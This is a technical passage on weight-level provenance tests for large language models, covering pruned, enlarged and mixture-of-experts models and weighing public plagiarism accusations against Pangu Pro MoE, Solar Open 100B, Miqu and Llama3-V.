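The four Llama and Sheared-LLaMA models also have narrower layers than their sources. Llama 3.2-3B has a residual width of 3,072 instead of 4,096, and 8,192 neurons per MLP instead of 14,336. The neurons kept in its first layer come from throughout the original 14,336, not just the first 8,192. A variant of the test that first trains new MLPs to imitate the old ones can also link pruned siblings without their parent. It gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ for the first layers of Llama 3.2-1B and 3B.

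For the two Llama 3.2 models, a pair of layers counted as a match if its value was below 0.0001. Comparing 32 layers with 28 takes 896 tests, so if the values behave like p-values, the expected number of false matches is about 0.09. The threshold was 0.00001 for the smaller Sheared-LLaMA and 10⁻⁹⁰ for the remaining two models.

Zhang and Goldstein completed the layer map of Llama 3.2-1B with a different method. They first related the two models' residual streams through the embeddings, which gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for this pair, and then compared the value matrices of every pair of layers. Their map agrees with the 13 matches above and traces layers 12, 13 and 14 of the small model to layers 24, 27 and 30 of the large one. The middle of the 1B model therefore consists of every third layer of its source. Their derivation of the p-value assumes that both models have the same width, so for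 a pruned model the exact p-value needs more caution than the map.

Internal vectors are much less useful for this task. REEF, which compares them with CKA, gave uniformly high scores for many pairs of layers in the two Llama models. It also gave scores above 0.9 for some pairs of layers in two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Comparing spectra can identify a pruned model as a whole, but pruning makes the comparison less precise because deleting rows and columns lowers the singular values by amounts that depend on which rows and columns are deleted. Sheared-LLaMA, for example, came close to the thresholds of both GhostSpec and SELF. The neurons that survive pruning can still be matched one at a time.

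### Retraining an MLP at double width

When Zhu and colleagues retrained Vicuna's MLPs one at a time, as described earlier, they made each new MLP twice as wide as the original. They trained each new MLP for 10,000 steps to imitate the original on random Gaussian inputs, then compared it with the corresponding MLP in Llama 2.

| Retrained layer | Final training loss | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strongest result) | 0.0026 | 10⁻⁶¹⁴ |
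| 1 | 0.0048 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁹ |
| 14 | 0.0066 | 10⁻³²³ |
| 32 | 0.0114 | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 31 (weakest result) | 2.313 | 10⁻²⁶ |

The other 27 layers gave values between those of layers 3 and 14. Training produced neurons whose gate and up rows match the original ones. This is surprising, because a network with twice as many neurons could presumably imitate the old outputs in many ways.

The loss at layer 31 was nearly 200 times higher than at any other layer, so the new MLP had barely learned to imitate the old one. That probably explains the weak result, though a higher loss doesn't always mean a weaker match. Layer 2 had a slightly higher loss than layer 32 but a far stronger match, at 10⁻⁴⁸⁵.

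The experiment didn't test the decoy split. It used synthetic inputs and left the other 31 MLPs and all the attention weights in place.

### SOLAR and Mistral

SOLAR is a useful test case because its construction is public and its developer trained it further after joining the layers. Zhang and Goldstein compared the value matrices of its 48 layers with those of Mistral 7B and correctly identified the construction as Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. REEF produced only a blurred pattern for the same pair.

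The general procedure ends by looking for the best one-to-one matching that keeps the layers in order. This suits pruned models but would mislead an examiner of SOLAR, whose layer 24 comes from Mistral's layer 24 and whose layer 25 comes from Mistral's layer 9. An ordered matching can therefore account for at most 32 of SOLAR's 48 layers. The full table of scores shows both runs of copied layers. An examiner can also detect the repetition without a reference model, because SOLAR's layers 9 to 24 should resemble its own layers 25 to 40.

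Liu and colleagues tested the same pair with their Functional Network Fingerprint (FNF), which compares how groups of neurons respond to text. They included Mistral-11B, a community model that someone enlarged in the same way:

| Pair | FNF | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | 0.582 | 0.992 |
| SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B | 0.796 | 0.332 |

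The paper concludes that FNF finds the common origin and CKA doesn't. This is true for the two pairs that include SOLAR, but Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B got nearly the maximum CKA score.

SOLAR's FNF score of 0.574 is well above 0.38, the highest score for models from different developers. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.537 with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.575 with Qwen1.5-7B. Liu and colleagues count these as relatives because they belong to one family, which doesn't establish that they share weights. Models that one company trains on similar data might score this high from separate initializations. SOLAR's score is therefore a reason to compare the weights, but the layer map from the value matrices is far better evidence.

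The fingerprint also worked after heavy pruning. When four different methods each removed half the parameters, Llama 2's chat version scored between 0.501 and 0.945 against its original, and Vicuna between 0.675 and 0.969. CKA fell to 0.277 and 0.001 for one of these methods, which removes whole neurons. The lowest FNF score is below that of the two Qwen2.5 models, so a pruned copy can score as low as models that are only from the same family.

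### Combinations that remain untested

Each published test covers only part of what a copyist could do. SOLAR and Mistral-11B gained layers but kept Mistral's residual width. The Llama 3.2 and Sheared-LLaMA models lost width, but nobody disguised them. Zhu and colleagues tried their test on rotated copies, but those copies kept their original size. Liu and colleagues tried reordering and scaling but not rotation. A rotation mixes the coordinates from which FNF forms its groups, so it may well change the FNF score.

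None of these experiments widens a large language model exactly, rotates its residual stream and then trains it on hundreds of billions of tokens. The separate results give some reason to expect that matching would still work, since it survived long training in Llemma and a rotation doesn't change how neurons respond. But the errors could compound. Training makes the repeated gate rows that expose a decoy split less alike, and if the examiner can no longer group those neurons, the robust test may miss the copy.

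Before examining an enlarged model, an examiner can test the chosen method on a model they have enlarged themselves. To make one, they can take a public model, split its neurons with decoys, pad and rotate its residual stream, and train the result for a few billion tokens.

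## Recognising reordered experts and models upcycled from dense ones

Developers can also enlarge a model by replacing each MLP with several, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. The result is a mixture-of-experts model, and a model without experts is called dense. Mixture-of-experts models have an additional exact symmetry, because their experts can be stored in any order. A mixture-of-experts model made from a dense one usually starts with the dense model's attention weights and embeddings, but its experts may start with all, some or none of the dense model's MLP neurons.

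### The layer and its extra symmetry

A mixture-of-experts layer contains n MLPs, called experts, and a small matrix, called the router, which has one row per expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the token's normalized vector. In the usual design, the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, applies a softmax to those scores to get weights that sum to 1, and adds up the experts' outputs using these weights. Mixtral 8x7B runs 2 of its 8 experts for each token. DeepSeekMoE runs 6 of 64, plus two shared experts that process every token.

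A mixture-of-experts layer outputs a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so someone copying a model can reorder the experts without changing the result if they reorder the router's rows to match. Many routers also have a bias or balancing term for each expert, which spreads the work more evenly, and these terms have to move too. Eight experts can be ordered in 40,320 ways per layer, and 64 in about 10⁸⁹. Within each expert, the neurons can be reordered and rescaled as in a dense MLP. Shared experts whose outputs are added with equal weight act as one wide MLP, so neurons can also move between them.

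The router also has the shift symmetry described earlier for the unembedding F. Adding the same vector to every row affects neither the softmax nor the choice of experts. In this example with k = 2, the copyist moved expert 3 to the front and added (5, −3) to every row:

| Expert | Router row | Score for (1, 1) | Row minus average row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (1.67, −0.33) |
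| Original 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.33, 0.67) |
| Original 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1.33, −0.33) |
| Copy 1 | (4, −3) | 1 | (−1.33, −0.33) |
| Copy 2 | (7, −3) | 4 | (1.67, −0.33) |
| Copy 3 | (5, −2) | 3 | (−0.33, 0.67) |

Both versions run original experts 1 and 2 with weights 0.73 and 0.27. Subtracting the average row removes the shift and leaves the same three rows in a different order. If a router applies a sigmoid to each score separately instead of a softmax, the shift changes the weights, so it is not a symmetry.

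Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove that reordering and shifting are the router's only symmetries when k is at least 2. Their proof covers ReLU experts and has two main conditions. In every region of input space, however small, any two experts must give different outputs for some input, and the differences between successive router rows must be linearly independent. The theorem determines what an expert does only on inputs the router sends to it, so an expert that is never selected can have any weights. When k = 1, the router always gives the selected expert a weight of 1, so multiplying the whole router by a positive number also leaves the output unchanged.

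### Grouped routing

Some models restrict which experts can run together, which also restricts how someone copying the model can reorder them. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a Huawei model whose origin is publicly disputed. Each layer has 64 routed experts in eight groups of eight, and four shared experts. The router applies one softmax to all 64 scores, then picks the highest-scoring expert in each group. Huawei places each group on its own device, so every device gets the same amount of work.

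Moving an expert to another group changes the output, because a token can use two experts from different groups but only the higher-scoring of two in the same group. Reordering the experts within each group, or the groups themselves, leaves the output unchanged. With 8 groups of 8 experts, there are 8! orders for each group and 8! for the groups themselves, which gives (8!)⁹, or about 3 × 10⁴¹, arrangements. Without groups, there would be 64!, or about 10⁸⁹. Adding a vector to the router rows preserves the output only if all 64 rows get the same vector, because a different shift for one group would change that group's share of the softmax.

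An examiner who compares two models with this design should match groups first and then experts within each pair of groups.

### Matching experts, then neurons

To align two mixture-of-experts models, Tran and colleagues first pair the experts and then match the neurons within each pair. Both steps are assignment problems. They pair the experts in one of two ways:

- by router rows, after subtracting the average row
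- by the products of each expert's weight matrices with their own transposes, which don't depend on the order of the neurons

For a Llama-type model, the examiner first has to undo any rotation of the residual stream and fold γ into both the router and the experts. The examiner can then safely compare the products GᵀG and DU, computed from the folded weights, because reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change them.

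Tran and colleagues tested both ways on image models with four experts in one layer, comparing the chosen order with all 24 possible ones. The chosen order's average rank was between 2.1 and 4.6. It was usually not the best, but it lowered the loss barrier almost as much as the best order did. Poor orders were little better than no alignment. Because the researchers had trained these experts from separate random initializations, no order was truly correct, as one would be if one model were a reordered copy of the other.

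The examiner can usually tell from the neuron matching if two experts have been wrongly paired. In a copy of a model trained from scratch, nearly all the neurons have large margins when the pair is correct and small margins when it is wrong. With 64 small experts, the examiner can match the neurons of all 4,096 possible pairs. DeepSeekMoE's experts have 1,408 neurons each, so this takes about 11 trillion steps per layer, less than four times the work of matching one MLP of Llama 3.1-8B.

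Wrong pairs are harder to notice when the reference model's experts were all initialised from the same dense MLP, because the neurons of any two experts may then match clearly. The examiner therefore has to check how similar the matched neurons are. A lightly trained copy should have cosines close to 1 for the right expert and lower ones for the others. The router rows are a useful cross-check because they are initialised randomly.

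If nobody has shuffled the experts, their order is evidence of whether two models are related. The exact test of Zhu and colleagues also applies to experts because, like neurons, they have an arbitrary order. For two independent models with eight experts in each of 32 layers, the chance that the best pairing keeps the original order in every layer is about 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

### Growing experts from a dense model

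*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic method for building a mixture-of-experts model from a dense one. The method replaces half of the MLPs with mixture-of-experts layers, makes every expert a full copy of the old MLP, and gives the router random weights. It copies everything else from the dense model. In the paper's language experiment, a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's training computation to catch up with the upcycled one.

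If the weights of the selected experts sum to 1, a layer whose experts are all copies of the dense MLP gives the same output as that MLP, whatever the router's weights are. The experts then diverge in training because the router sends them different tokens, but they may not diverge enough. *Skywork-MoE* (2024) warns that starting with identical experts can hinder diversification, and *DeRS* (2025) finds so much redundancy in the experts of models upcycled by simple copying that it stores them with far fewer parameters. Most later variants therefore make the experts different from the start.

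In *Drop-Upcycling* Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) copy the dense MLP into every expert, then replace a randomly chosen share r of each expert's neurons with random numbers of the same mean and spread. They replace a neuron's gate row, up row and column of D together. They trained models with eight experts on 500 billion tokens, starting from a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, and averaged the scores on 12 tasks:

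| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 34.5 |
| Whole copies | 37.4 |
| Whole copies with noise on half the weights | 39.1 |
| Half the neurons replaced (r = 0.5) | 40.3 |
| All expert neurons replaced (r = 1) | 38.9 |

Replacing all the expert neurons worked better than copying them unchanged, so a developer can have good technical reasons to discard the weights an examiner would most like to find.

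Nakamura and colleagues also tested Branch-Train-MiX, which trains copies of a dense model on different data and combines their MLPs as experts. In their version, three copies and the original each supplied two experts, and the attention weights were averaged across all four models. The resulting model reached 38.6, but it used 300 billion more training tokens.

Other developers build narrow experts from parts of a dense MLP. *Marco-MoE* (2026) cuts the MLP into equal slices and multiplies their outputs by the number of slices. With an all-zero router, every slice gets equal weight, so running all of them reproduces the dense MLP exactly. *Marco-MoE* then expands the model and applies Drop-Upcycling. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) also divides a dense model's neurons without duplicating them. *Mamoda2.5* (2026), a multimodal model, fills each expert with 1,024 neurons drawn at random from the 14,336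 in the dense MLP.

The source can also be another mixture-of-experts model. *Grove MoE* (2025) takes its experts, attention and normalization from an existing one and adds small modules that initially output zero.

### Traces to look for

All the variants that start from a single dense model copy its attention weights, so the attention tests in the earlier sections apply directly. The embeddings are usually copied too, and Zhang and Goldstein's embedding test doesn't depend on the number of experts. They explicitly count upcycling as shared ancestry.

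The table shows what the experts look like before further training. Its entries follow from the algebra, assuming that noise and replacement weights are about as large as the original weights.

| Method | Cosine between two experts | Comparison with the dense MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole copies | 1 | cosine 1 |
| Copies with noise on half the weights | 0.67 | cosine 0.82 |
| Drop-Upcycling, r = 0.5 | 0.25 | cosine 0.5; half the neurons are exact copies |
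| Separate slices | about 0, even after matching | every neuron has an exact counterpart |
| 1,024 random neurons out of 14,336 | about 0; after matching, 7% of neurons are identical | every neuron has an exact counterpart |
| All neurons replaced | about 0 | no counterpart |

In Drop-Upcycling with r = 0.5, each expert keeps half the dense neurons, so any two experts share about a quarter of the dense neurons. Eight experts together keep 99.6% of them, because each neuron has a 1 in 256 chance of being replaced in all eight. The examiner should match each expert with the dense MLP separately, because a single matching for the whole layer would use each dense neuron only once, and several experts may contain a copy of the same neuron.

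The examiner should also compare individual neurons, because an average can hide how the changes are distributed. A cosine of 0.5 between an expert and the dense MLP might mean that every neuron has changed considerably, or that half are intact and half are new. Only the second pattern suggests Drop-Upcycling.

Comparing the two models' hyperparameters is a quick first check. *OLMoE* (2024) points out that an upcycled model has to keep some of the dense model's. A different residual width or number of heads rules out the simplest upcycling methods, but someone could have widened the model as well as upcycling it.

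### Measured similarity between experts

*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the experts of three public models. In Mixtral 8x7B, the cosine similarity between experts in the same layer was mostly 0.2 to 0.4, and their similarity to the corresponding MLP of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same developer, was about 0.6. Similarities were lower in layers 22 to 30. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, both trained from scratch, the similarity between experts was close to zero.

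Reordering neurons to maximize similarity barely changed the result for Mixtral, because its neurons were already mostly in matching positions. The rank correlation between the old and new orders averaged 0.75 for Mixtral and about zero for the other two models. In those two, reordering raised the similarities, but only to values on the order of 0.01. Such values are not evidence of common origin, because reordering also raises the similarity of random rows, by up to about 0.07 at DeepSeekMoE's width.

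Lo and colleagues conjecture that Mixtral was upcycled from Mistral, though its developer hasn't disclosed how it was trained. Their similarity measurements are consistent with each other. If each expert is the dense MLP plus an independent change, and has a cosine of c with the dense MLP, then two experts should have a cosine of about c². For c = 0.6 this gives 0.36, which is within the measured range.

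The same numbers don't show which model came first, because averaging eight experts with a cosine of 0.3 between each pair gives an MLP with a cosine of 0.62 to each expert. Upcycling is the more natural explanation because Mistral 7B came out before Mixtral.

*SlimMoE* (2025) looked for the most similar neuron to each neuron in another expert of the same model. These pairs were much more similar in Mixtral than in Phi-3.5-MoE, and they tended to occupy the same position in their respective experts only in Mixtral.

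The evidence on Qwen's models is less clear. *PuzzleMoE* (2025) found an average correlation between experts of 0.0000 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.0006 for DeepSeekMoE, and a higher value for Mixtral. But it compared weights position by position, so experts made from separate slices, or from copies with their neurons shuffled before training, would also give zero. OLMoE lists Qwen2 among the models that used upcycling. Nakamura and colleagues think Qwen2's mixture-of-experts model may have used a method similar to Drop-Upcycling, but they find its technical report too brief to be sure. Settling the question from the weights would require matching each expert's neurons with those of candidate dense models.

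### What Solar Open 2 reused

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters as scaled up from Solar Open 1, which has 102 billion. That might suggest that the new experts are copies of the old ones, but none of the routed experts are. Solar Open 2 took only 5.69 billion parameters from its predecessor, or 2.3% of its total:

| Part of Solar Open 2 | Reused parameters | What is new |
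|---|---|---|
| Embedding and output layer | 1.61 billion | nothing |
| Softmax attention, 12 layers | 0.91 billion | an output gate |
| Linear attention, 36 layers | 2.42 billion (query and output matrices) | keys, values and other parts |
| Shared expert | 0.75 billion | nothing |
| Routed experts and router | none | all 241.7 billion |

The developers also copied the few normalization weights. Linear attention reduces computation by summarizing earlier tokens in a state of fixed size. The developers started the routed experts from random weights because 128 old experts have no one-to-one correspondence with 320 new ones, and because duplicated experts might stay too similar. In a test with a 200-billion-parameter version, even this small amount of reuse reduced the training needed to reach a given loss to 12.6 billion tokens, from 21.5 billion with a fully random start.

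By the definition used here, the two models share ancestry, but many tests would compare the wrong weights. Even if every reused weight had stayed exactly the same, the similarity averaged over all parameters would be only about 0.023. Comparing the routed experts should find no sign of shared ancestry. The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V would also be poor evidence in the 36 linear-attention layers, because each multiplies an inherited matrix by a new random one. In those layers, the examiner should align the residual streams and then compare the query and output matrices on their own.

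Solar Open 2 then trained on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly 16 times as many as Llemma did after Llama 2. Because its copied and new parts are documented, it would be a demanding test of whether the traces in embeddings, attention and the shared expert survive that much training.

### Long training and misleading similarity

Training erodes the similarity between experts faster than their similarity to the dense ancestor, because the cosine between two experts is roughly the square of each expert's cosine with the ancestor. When each expert's cosine with the ancestor has fallen to 0.1, the cosine between two experts is about 0.01. At width 4096, matching unrelated rows gives a cosine of about 0.06, so the ancestor may still be recognisable when the experts no longer resemble one another. An examiner who has a candidate ancestor should therefore compare the experts with it directly.

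Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, speeds up the loss of the inherited values. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, it reduces an inherited weight to 37% of its original size over 100,000 steps unless gradient updates restore it. These updates also make up a growing share of the weight.

Experts can also resemble one another without coming from a dense model. A developer might start all of them from the same random numbers, either on purpose or through a software error. *SlimMoE* suggests a tailored initialization as a possible reason for the similarity of Mixtral's experts. Similarity among experts within one model is therefore no evidence of copying from outside. Even if the experts come from a dense model, that model may be the developer's own.

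A few large coordinates can raise the cosine similarity between all neurons, especially after an uneven γ is folded into the weights. To check for this, the examiner can shuffle the neurons of one expert and compute the raw similarity again. If the similarity hardly changes, it comes from directions that all the neurons share rather than from matching neurons.

Comparing outputs can also be misleading. Lo and colleagues found that Grok-1's experts gave very similar outputs for the same token, although their weights were almost entirely dissimilar. They suspect each expert is large enough to learn much the same behaviour on its own.

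If two developers separately upcycle the same public dense model, their models' attention weights and experts may match closely even though neither developer copied the other. To check for copying, the examiner can subtract the dense MLP from the experts of both models and compare the remainders. If one model is a copy of the other, the remainders should match expert by expert, and so should the centred router rows. Separately upcycled models start with different random routers, so there is no reason to expect their router rows to match.

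## Judging public accusations of copied weights

Two recent accusations of copied weights, against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE (July 2025) and Upstage's Solar Open 100B (January 2026), relied on statistics that are quick to compute but hard to interpret. Both companies deny copying. The evidence is much better in two other cases, Miqu and Llama3-V.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, the model with grouped experts, on 30 June 2025. Soon afterwards, a group calling itself Honest AGI posted an analysis on GitHub. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) allege that Huawei upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to make Pangu and misreported the model's origin. Their paper lists six names but no institution, and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* describes the analysis as anonymous. The analysis has since disappeared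 from GitHub, but the Wayback Machine has a copy.

The statistic is the standard deviation of all the entries in a matrix. Computing it for the query, key, value and output matrices gives four profiles with one value per layer. Yoon and colleagues shift and scale each profile to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then correlate the profiles of two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, they stretch the shorter profile by linear interpolation.

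The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Known derivatives matched well. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia fine-tuned from it, have virtually identical profiles. The closest precedent for the alleged copying is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from Qwen-1.8B. Yoon and colleagues report strong similarities for this pair but give no figure.

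They also write that the Pangu and Qwen curves are often indistinguishable, but their correlations suggest otherwise. When two profiles have standard deviation 1 and correlation r, the mean squared gap between them is 2(1 − r). The typical gap is therefore 0.52 standard deviations for the query matrices and 0.23 for the output matrices.

### What a standard-deviation profile measures

The entries of a large weight matrix average nearly zero, so their standard deviation is almost the same as their root mean square. It therefore measures the overall size of the matrix. Yoon and colleagues say that permutations and linear projections don't affect their method. This is right for permutations, but most of the other listed symmetries can change the profiles:

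| Change to the copy | Effect on the profiles |
|---|---|
| Reordering heads or residual coordinates | none |
| Rotating the residual stream | almost none, if the examiner folds γ in both models |
| Choosing a new γ in each layer | changes queries, keys and values |
| Scaling queries up and keys down | changes queries and keys |
| Changing the value-output basis | can change values and outputs |

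Suppose the value matrices of three layers have standard deviations of 0.020, 0.022 and 0.024. A copyist multiplies these matrices by 1.2, 1 and 1/1.2, and divides the output matrices by the same factors. The model's output stays the same, but the value profile becomes 0.024, 0.022 and 0.020, so its correlation with the original falls from 1 to −1. Rescaling the whole profile doesn't undo this, because it removes only a factor that all the layers share. The examiner can avoid this problem by comparing the sizes of the folded products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, in which the factors cancel.

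These changes help a copyist escape detection. An honest developer has to worry about false matches instead. Standard deviations often change gradually from layer to layer, and two gradual curves can correlate strongly by chance. Here are two invented profiles, again in thousandths:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18.2 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Model B | 18.4 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
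| A minus trend | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| B minus trend | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.954. Both follow the same upward trend, a straight line from 18 to 22. Once we subtract that line, the correlation between the small remainders is exactly zero. In a copy, the remainders should match too, so an examiner should also correlate them.

A smooth profile also contains less evidence than its number of layers suggests. If a 48-layer profile behaves like five independent points, two unrelated profiles would reach a correlation of 0.927 about once in 85 pairs. A comparison of twelve models contains 66 pairs, so it could easily produce one such match by chance. All four Pangu profiles scored high, but the same training settings shape all of them, so together they are weaker evidence against coincidence than four independent matches would be.

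The control pairs suggest that unrelated models share a trend, since their correlations fall between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of scattering around zero. Correlations within the Qwen family reach 0.9, close to the Pangu figure, but some of those models may share weights. For example, Zhang and Goldstein couldn't tell from the technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B was trained further from Qwen2-7B.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the same statistic under the name PDF. It compared pairs of models with independent origins with pairs from the same series, which are models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially, and a threshold of 0.92 didn't separate them. These scores run from 0 to 1. If they are linearly rescaled correlations, 0.92 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84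 and isn't directly comparable with Pangu's 0.927.

Chen and colleagues' proposed replacement is the square root of the sum of squared singular values in each layer. This is nearly the same statistic, because a matrix's squared singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries. When a matrix has the same shape in every layer, the two profiles differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect correlation. The replacement separated the two groups better, probably because it also includes the MLP matrices.

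PDF did well in the LeaFBench comparison, and Chen and colleagues also found that models with a common base scored high. So the profiles contain information about ancestry, but similar training settings can raise the score too.

Yoon and colleagues add that the MLP profiles of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B look alike, whereas those of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B don't. They conclude that such a match is extremely unlikely to arise independently. One contrasting pair is not enough to estimate how unlikely such a match is.

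### Huawei's reply and stronger tests

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. According to The Decoder, the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, not by continuing to train another provider's model. In the Yicai news report *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Zhang (2025) quotes the lab as saying that some components draw on open-source code from other language models, with the required copyright notices.

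Reused code doesn't prove that weights were copied, because two teams can train models with the same code from different random starts. New code doesn't rule out copying either, since a copied model can run on it. Neither news report mentions a weight comparison or training records from Huawei.

Huawei has published the weights, so outsiders can run better tests. Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu Pro MoE in their comparison of 25 models and list it as a model of unclear origin. They show its result only in a chart and don't discuss it.

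An examiner can also test a prediction that follows from the allegation. Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave random embeddings to the unmatched tokens. If so, the matching tokens would have started with Qwen's embeddings, and Procrustes alignment should find a common set of coordinates. Even if Huawei had replaced every embedding, the inherited layers would probably have forced the new ones into the old coordinates, as they did in the Qwen2.5-0.5B experiment. After alignment, the examiner could compare the value matrices layer by layer, and each expert's neurons with those of Qwen's MLPs.

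A negative result would be harder to interpret, because even a copy might match the original only weakly after as much training as Pangu received. Yoon and colleagues give that amount as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. The examiner would need to show that the test still detects a known descendant after comparable training.

The published evidence doesn't prove the allegation. The correlation justified a closer look, but not the charge of fabrication that Yoon and colleagues made in the same paper.

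### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

Upstage built Solar Open 100B, the predecessor of Solar Open 2, for a South Korean government programme that requires models trained from scratch. The science ministry's criteria include random initial weights and a fully traceable training history. KoreaTechDesk wrote on 3 January 2026 that Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, had reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the LayerNorm parameters of Solar Open and those of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned the Chinese model.

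These parameters are the normalization scales γ, which many model files label "layernorm" even if the model uses RMSNorm. Developers normally set every γ to 1 before training, so the γ vectors of two independent models start with a cosine similarity of exactly 1, while the cosine similarity between their weight matrices starts near 0. Training spreads out the γ values, but most of them usually stay positive, and this alone keeps the cosine high.

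Here are three vectors with four coordinates each:

| Vector | Values of γ | Cosine with A | Pearson correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20, 0.80, 1.20, 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| B, unrelated | 1.20, 1.20, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.962 | 0 |
| C, a fine-tuned copy of A | 1.21, 0.79, 1.19, 0.81 | 0.99995 | 0.999 |

A and B share nothing except a mean of 1, yet their cosine similarity is 0.962. The Pearson correlation subtracts the mean first, so it clearly distinguishes the copy from the unrelated vector.

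For two long unrelated vectors with the same mean μ and standard deviation s, the cosine is about

1 / (1 + s²/μ²)

Values that vary by about 18% around their mean give 0.968, the figure in the accusation. A variation of 10% gives 0.99, and 23% gives 0.95. An accuser can therefore get quite different figures from the same two models by choosing different layers, even if the models are independent.

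Solar Open has a width of 4,096, so the Pearson correlation between one of its γ vectors and an unrelated one should typically lie within about 0.016 of zero. A lightly fine-tuned copy should score close to 1. A low correlation would rule out a careless copy but not one whose maker replaced γ.

### Upstage's public session

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation at a public session in Seoul on 2 January. He presented training logs, checkpoints and loss curves, and argued that LayerNorm parameters are naturally similar across transformer models. Upstage also calculated Pearson correlations and reported no overlap with the Chinese model. Pearson correlation is the right correction, but KoreaTechDesk doesn't give the values.

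KoreaTechDesk also reports that only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched those of GLM-4.5-Air. Taken literally, this is weak evidence against copying, because a single rotation changes nearly every weight of a copy. But the figure may instead be the share of the model's parameters that Ko compared. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives the model 48 layers and 102.6 billion parameters. With the usual two normalizations per layer and one at the end, each with 4,096 scales, the model has 97 × 4,096 = 397,312 normalization scales, or about 0.0004% of its parameters.

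A high starting value on the loss curves doesn't rule out copied layers. Solar Open has its own tokenizer with 196,608 tokens, and a model that gives all of them equal probability has a loss of ln 196,608, or about 12.2. Training would start from about the same loss if a developer copied the inner layers of another model and added blank embeddings for a new vocabulary.

The earliest checkpoint is more informative. If Upstage started from random weights, the matrices in that checkpoint should look like random numbers and match nothing in GLM-4.5-Air. An inspector would still have to confirm that the later checkpoints came from it, for instance by re-running short stretches of training.

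The architecture doesn't settle the question either. Upstage says it deliberately kept its expert configuration close to those of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5, with eight of 128 routed experts active per token and one shared expert. That explains some of the resemblance without copied weights. But GLM-4.5 begins with dense layers, while Solar Open has none, and Upstage describes its expert width and vocabulary size as distinctive. Fine-tuning doesn't change the shapes of matrices, so if GLM-4.5-Air is built like GLM-4.5 in these respects, fine-tuning alone can't have produced Solar Open. The technical report comes from the accused company and is dated three days after the session, but anyone can check the shapes in the released files.

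Lim Sung-bin, a statistics professor at Korea University, said that cosine similarity alone can't establish plagiarism and called for checks of variance and distribution. The Pangu case shows that those checks need controls too. The science ministry announced another round of verification before its evaluation in mid-January.

The 96.8% figure barely supports the accusation, because independent models could easily score as high. Upstage's records favour its account, but outsiders have to trust that they are genuine. A third-party comparison of the attention matrices and experts would be better evidence than anything either side has presented.

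### Miqu and Llama 2

The model Miqu-70B leaked from the French company Mistral. The up-row test of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, linked it to Llama 2 70B.

This is much stronger evidence than a profile of standard deviations, because similar data or training settings don't produce a shared neuron order. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, about 2.3 million in total. A standard-deviation profile of the same model would have only 80 numbers for each type of matrix, and training settings could influence all of them.

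The match establishes that Miqu and Llama 2 share ancestry, whatever Mistral says about how it trained Miqu, but it doesn't establish misuse. Meta released Llama 2's weights for others to build on, so whether Mistral broke any rule depends on the licence and on how Mistral used them.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In June 2024, a GitHub user accused the makers of Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text, of taking their work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), an early version of the paper on MDIR, treats the case as established plagiarism. It names the source as MiniCPM-o 2.6, but the complaint it cites has the older MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 in its title.

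The evidence he describes is behavioural. The prompts were rare ancient inscriptions, which he calls oracle-bone script, and the expected answers were their modern Chinese equivalents. A model is unlikely to produce the right answers unless its training included these pairs, directly or through another model.

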